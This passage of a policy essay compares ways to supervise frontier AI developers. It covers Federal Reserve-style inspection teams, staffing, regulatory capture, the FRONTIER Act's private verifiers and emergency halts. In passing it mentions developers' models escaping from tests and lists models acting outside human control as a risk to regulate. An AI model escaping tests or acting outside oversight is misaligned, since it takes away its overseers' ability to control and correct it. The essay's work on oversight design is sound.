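Wills's model comes from banking. *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues, 2017) describes how the New York branch of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, supervises the largest financial companies. The branch assigns a team to each company. The head of the team deals with the chief executive and the board, while other members follow the company's finances, its main businesses or a particular kind of risk.

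Much of the work is continuous monitoring. The team receives daily, weekly and monthly reports, can ask for any other report the company produces, and meets managers regularly. Members often ask several people the same question, because inconsistent answers can reveal a problem. They might ask a manager, "How did you get comfortable with that decision?" If an answer worries them, they can investigate further or begin a formal examination.

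Some examinations are horizontal, meaning supervisors study one issue at several companies at the same time. As soon as OpenAI announced the Hugging Face breach in July 2026, a supervisor could have used a horizontal examination to ask every developer about escapes from tests.

Governments give companies this much attention in only a few industries, chiefly banking and nuclear power. Frontier AI shares the features that make it worthwhile there:

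- **Gaming.** A company can learn to fill in a fixed form well without becoming safer. It is harder to prepare for an examiner who may ask for anything.
- **Complexity.** A newcomer may need months to understand how one of these companies works.
- **Speed.** A company that looked safe at its last inspection may be in trouble before the next.
- **High stakes.** A failure could do enormous harm to people outside the company.
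- **Few companies.** Close attention is expensive, so governments can afford it only for a small group.

These features explain why governments supervise banks, but they don't show that supervision works. Tarullo (2026), a former Federal Reserve governor, points out that Congress has never specified how safe supervisors should make banks. Supervisors have therefore had to decide which practices to stop, and people can blame them at least partly for almost any bank failure, as happened in spring 2023. An AI supervisor would have the same problem unless the law specified which risks it must reduce and by how much.

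### How many inspectors would it take?

A rough estimate for 2014 is that the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 staff on each of the eight largest US banks, or 120 to 160 people. The New York branch's own records give a similar number per company. Eisenbach and colleagues counted the equivalent of 137 full-time staff on its company teams and 104 risk specialists, which comes to about 21 people for each of roughly a dozen companies. (Some of these were insurers or foreign banks.)

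At 21 people each, five leading AI developers would need about 105 inspectors. The table shows how many people each developer would get now if the EU and UK bodies divided their staff equally among the five:

| Overseer | Staff | Staff per company |
|---|---|---|
| New York Fed, 2014 | 241 | 21 |
| EU AI Office, safety and compliance units, mid-2026 | 71 | 14 |
| The same units with the posts planned for 2027 | About 111 | 22 |
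| UK AI Security Institute, technical staff, August 2025 | About 90 | 18 |
| METR at Anthropic, autumn 2026 | 6 | 6 |
| California, New York and Illinois | No inspectors | 0 |

The European figures are surprisingly close to the bank figure, but they overstate the AI Office's relative staffing. Its two units also deal with dozens of smaller companies and with questions about the rules, while the New York Fed's figures count only the hours staff spent on the banks being compared. Other agencies also supervised parts of those banks, so the total number of bank examiners was higher. The UK institute does a lot of research and has no power to inspect anyone.

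Money shouldn't be a serious obstacle. If an inspector cost $500,000 a year including overheads, a team of 20 would cost $10 million. A bill now before Congress would apply its toughest duties to developers that have spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years. For the smallest of these developers, the team would cost about 0.3% of a year's AI spending. Governments often charge banks for their supervision, and they could charge AI developers too.

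### Nothing settled to inspect against

Critics can reasonably ask what standard inspectors would apply, since experts don't yet agree on how dangerous a model may be. Schuett and colleagues propose starting with broad principles and adding rules as regulators learn more. Meanwhile, inspectors could hold each company to its own promises, but those promises may be weak.

Americans for Responsible Innovation would deal with weak promises by having the government set minimum standards for every developer's safety framework and update them regularly. New versions could not protect the public less than earlier ones. The government would still need to know what makes a framework good, but this is easier than knowing whether a particular model is safe.

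In a Hoover Institution working paper, Koonin accepts that people have legitimate reasons to worry about AI but asks whether the proposed rules fit the problem. He distinguishes rules on how people use AI, for example in hiring or medical diagnosis, from other kinds of AI regulation.

That distinction is useful, but rules on how customers use AI would miss models that only employees use. A paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues for regulating large developers as companies, much as American law treats banks and insurers. An inspectorate suits this approach because it could follow a company's work from one model to the next.

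### Inspectors who come to side with the company

Regulatory capture means that officials come to serve the industry they oversee. An examiner may hope for a well-paid job at the company they oversee, or gradually adopt its view of what is reasonable. Supervision carries a larger risk of capture than fixed rules, because supervisors have more discretion and do most of their work in private. The risk could be especially high in AI, where companies pay far more than governments.

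The Federal Reserve makes the heads of its teams at the largest banks change jobs within five years. Those in New York stayed an average of 2.3 years. The New York branch has also moved its teams out of the banks' buildings, partly to keep them independent. Team members spent about 90% of their hours on site in the decade before 2014, and about 55% in 2014.

AI regulators could copy both measures and make inspectors wait several years before joining a company they have inspected. Horizontal examinations would also help, because examiners are less likely to accept a developer's excuses if they have seen how others handle the same problem. However, moving inspectors often means losing some of what they know. The resident inspectors at Davis-Besse didn't understand what they saw, and a newcomer might have understood even less.

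### Scarce experts and valuable secrets

Governments struggle to hire AI specialists, as the EU's AI Office has found. But an inspectorate would need only around a hundred people, so a government could exempt them from its normal pay scales. Americans for Responsible Innovation suggests using the special hiring and pay rules of a US national laboratory. It expects the government could keep enough expertise but might eventually have more examinations than its staff could manage.

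Inspectors would also be a security risk. Anyone who can open a model's weights or read unpublished research is a target for spies, and an inspector with access to several companies would be an especially valuable one. Examining weights only on the developer's own machines would reduce this risk. Officials could read most other records from a government office, so an AI inspectorate would probably need fewer resident staff than the NRC does.

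### Slower releases, wider powers and smaller rivals

Londoño, who works at the libertarian Cato Institute, thinks official vetting of AI models would lead to regulatory capture, political interference and legal uncertainty. He argues that the FDA has sometimes ordered extra drug reviews for political reasons, and that an AI agency would probably punish companies the government disliked. He thinks the temptation to interfere would be greater with AI than with drugs because people use AI to write and express opinions. He also considers FDA-style approval too heavy-handed for a fast-moving technology.

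He doesn't want to leave everything to the White House, either. He wants Congress to pass a law that covers only significant risks, sets clear limits on what officials may do, and lets companies and scientists challenge officials' decisions.

His argument is persuasive against a regulator that can refuse a release for vague reasons, but weaker against inspection. A drug factory normally keeps working while inspectors check its records, and an AI company could too. The California study is mildly reassuring about the cost of inspection, but it examined single visits to firms averaging 34 employees. Constant supervision of a frontier developer would take up much more of its staff's time.

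Regulators also tend to acquire new duties. Wills would have the law confine supervisors to the most serious risks and leave the rest to other regulators. The plan from Americans for Responsible Innovation lists five subjects: biological, nuclear and similar weapons, hacking, automated AI research, harmful manipulation, and models acting outside human control. The regulator could add subjects but not remove any. Of these, harmful manipulation seems the most likely to draw officials into judging speech, which Londoño fears. The plan would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it, which would at least give lawmakers a chance to shorten the list.

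Large companies may be able to afford regulation more easily than their smaller rivals can. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, discusses this criticism of licensing and suggests combining safety rules with stronger competition rules and wide access to low-risk AI. It also suggests that developers remain liable for some kinds of harm even if they meet every licensing requirement, so that they don't treat safety as box-ticking.

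The simplest remedy is to exempt small companies. But a threshold based on computing power may miss dangerous models as developers learn to train capable models with less. The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the bill with the $10 billion threshold, would let officials raise its computing threshold but not lower it, which they would need to do if efficient models became the main concern.

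### Developers in other countries

A government could make inspection a condition of selling in its country, as the FDA does for foreign drug factories. But this condition would give the government little leverage over a developer that publishes its weights for anyone to download. The condition could also encourage a company to move its training abroad.

The best long-term remedy is probably an international agreement like the common rules for banks or the IAEA's nuclear safeguards. A national inspectorate would still be worth having without one, because it could inspect domestic developers, which in the United States include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

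### The designs on offer in 2026

*Certified Safe* proposes that companies get approval twice, in a process based on aircraft certification. Before training a large model, a company would give the regulator a timetable, a forecast of the model's capabilities, and proof of its security measures. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the company would plan an experiment to test each one. After training, the company would run the experiments and the regulator would check the results.

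Inspectors would monitor training under this scheme, so they could catch some problems early. But the regulator would have to write a complete list of what makes a model safe, and *Certified Safe* itself calls this a major challenge. It also warns that a company might use a model internally without approval. A regulator that required approval now would probably refuse some safe models and approve some dangerous ones.

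American lawmakers have been more interested in private verifiers. In June 2026, a bipartisan group of House members published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to hire a private verifier certified by CAISI, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the sponsors, argued that private organisations are "inherently more agile than a federal regulator" (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). The draft also required audits twice a year and protected the verifiers from liability, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Some in the industry objected to the auditing rules, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

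The sponsors developed part of the draft into the FRONTIER Act and introduced it on 23 July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows no progress since the House sent it to committee that day. The bill would require an annual audit of developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. Those above $10 billion would also need a licensed verifier, who could see unredacted records at any time. The bill has separate revenue thresholds.

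Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, calls it the most promising federal proposal so far. He likes that it leaves detailed technical standards out of the law, so verifiers can change their methods as models change. But verifiers would have to judge whether a developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's benefits to outweigh it, and two competent verifiers could easily disagree.

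The developer would choose its own verifier, a weakness that the Gujarat experiment on auditors' pay removed. The bill partly makes up for this by taking away a verifier's licence if a model it had verified turned out to be too risky, unless the developer had ignored the verifier's warning. This should make verifiers more careful, but only if somebody discovers their mistakes.

The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, even one that only employees use. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office explains that a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. The company could demand a hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order. This would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a model for this kind of risk.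 These limits would meet several of Londoño's complaints about the June order against Anthropic, though a future government might still restrict a model by citing a different reason.

In exchange, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on the same subjects. Its sponsors have the California, New York and Illinois laws in mind. Americans for Responsible Innovation would let states keep stricter rules.

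Its blueprint also starts with government examiners instead of private ones. One group would test the models, and another, modelled on the Federal Reserve's bank teams, would examine the company. The blueprint gives a good reason for having both. Tests can show that a model has crossed a danger threshold and the company has done nothing, while an examination can show that the company never ran its tests.

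Private verifiers would join later, and only for subjects where the government had certified that enough good ones existed. Eventually each developer would have two verifiers for each subject, one that it chose and one that the government assigned. A large difference between their findings would prompt a review. Developers would pay their fees through a fund run by the regulator, and no verifier could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer. Only the government would decide whether a safety framework was good enough.

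The government could order an emergency halt, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless officials asked a court to extend it. Three days might be too short to investigate a complicated risk but is enough to file the request, and the halt would continue while the court considered it.

A government could also require disclosure without inspection, perhaps with stronger powers to ask questions. *Radical Optionality* recommends reporting requirements and information-gathering powers as early steps that would build governments' expertise without hindering innovation much. This approach would suit a government that wasn't ready to create an inspectorate. Officials who could demand raw test logs would learn much more than California's can now, though they would still rely on the company to gather the files.

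| Design | Who examines developers | Who chooses the examiner | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervision (Wills) | Officials, continuously | Government | Delay a release or revoke a licence |
| Approval (*Certified Safe*) | Officials, from before training | Government | Refuse permission to train or release |
| FRONTIER Act | Private auditors and licensed verifiers | Developer | Emergency order, up to 90 days at a time |
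| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Officials, joined later by private verifiers | Government at first, later shared | Emergency halt, with a court's approval after 72 hours |
| Disclosure alone | Nobody, as a routine | Nobody | None |

The blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation seems the best of these, mainly because public examiners would look at both the model and the company, and courts would limit the examiners' power to stop a model. But it is complicated, and nobody has written it as a bill. Congress could get some of the same benefits by amending the FRONTIER Act so that the government assigns each verifier and pays it from a common fund.
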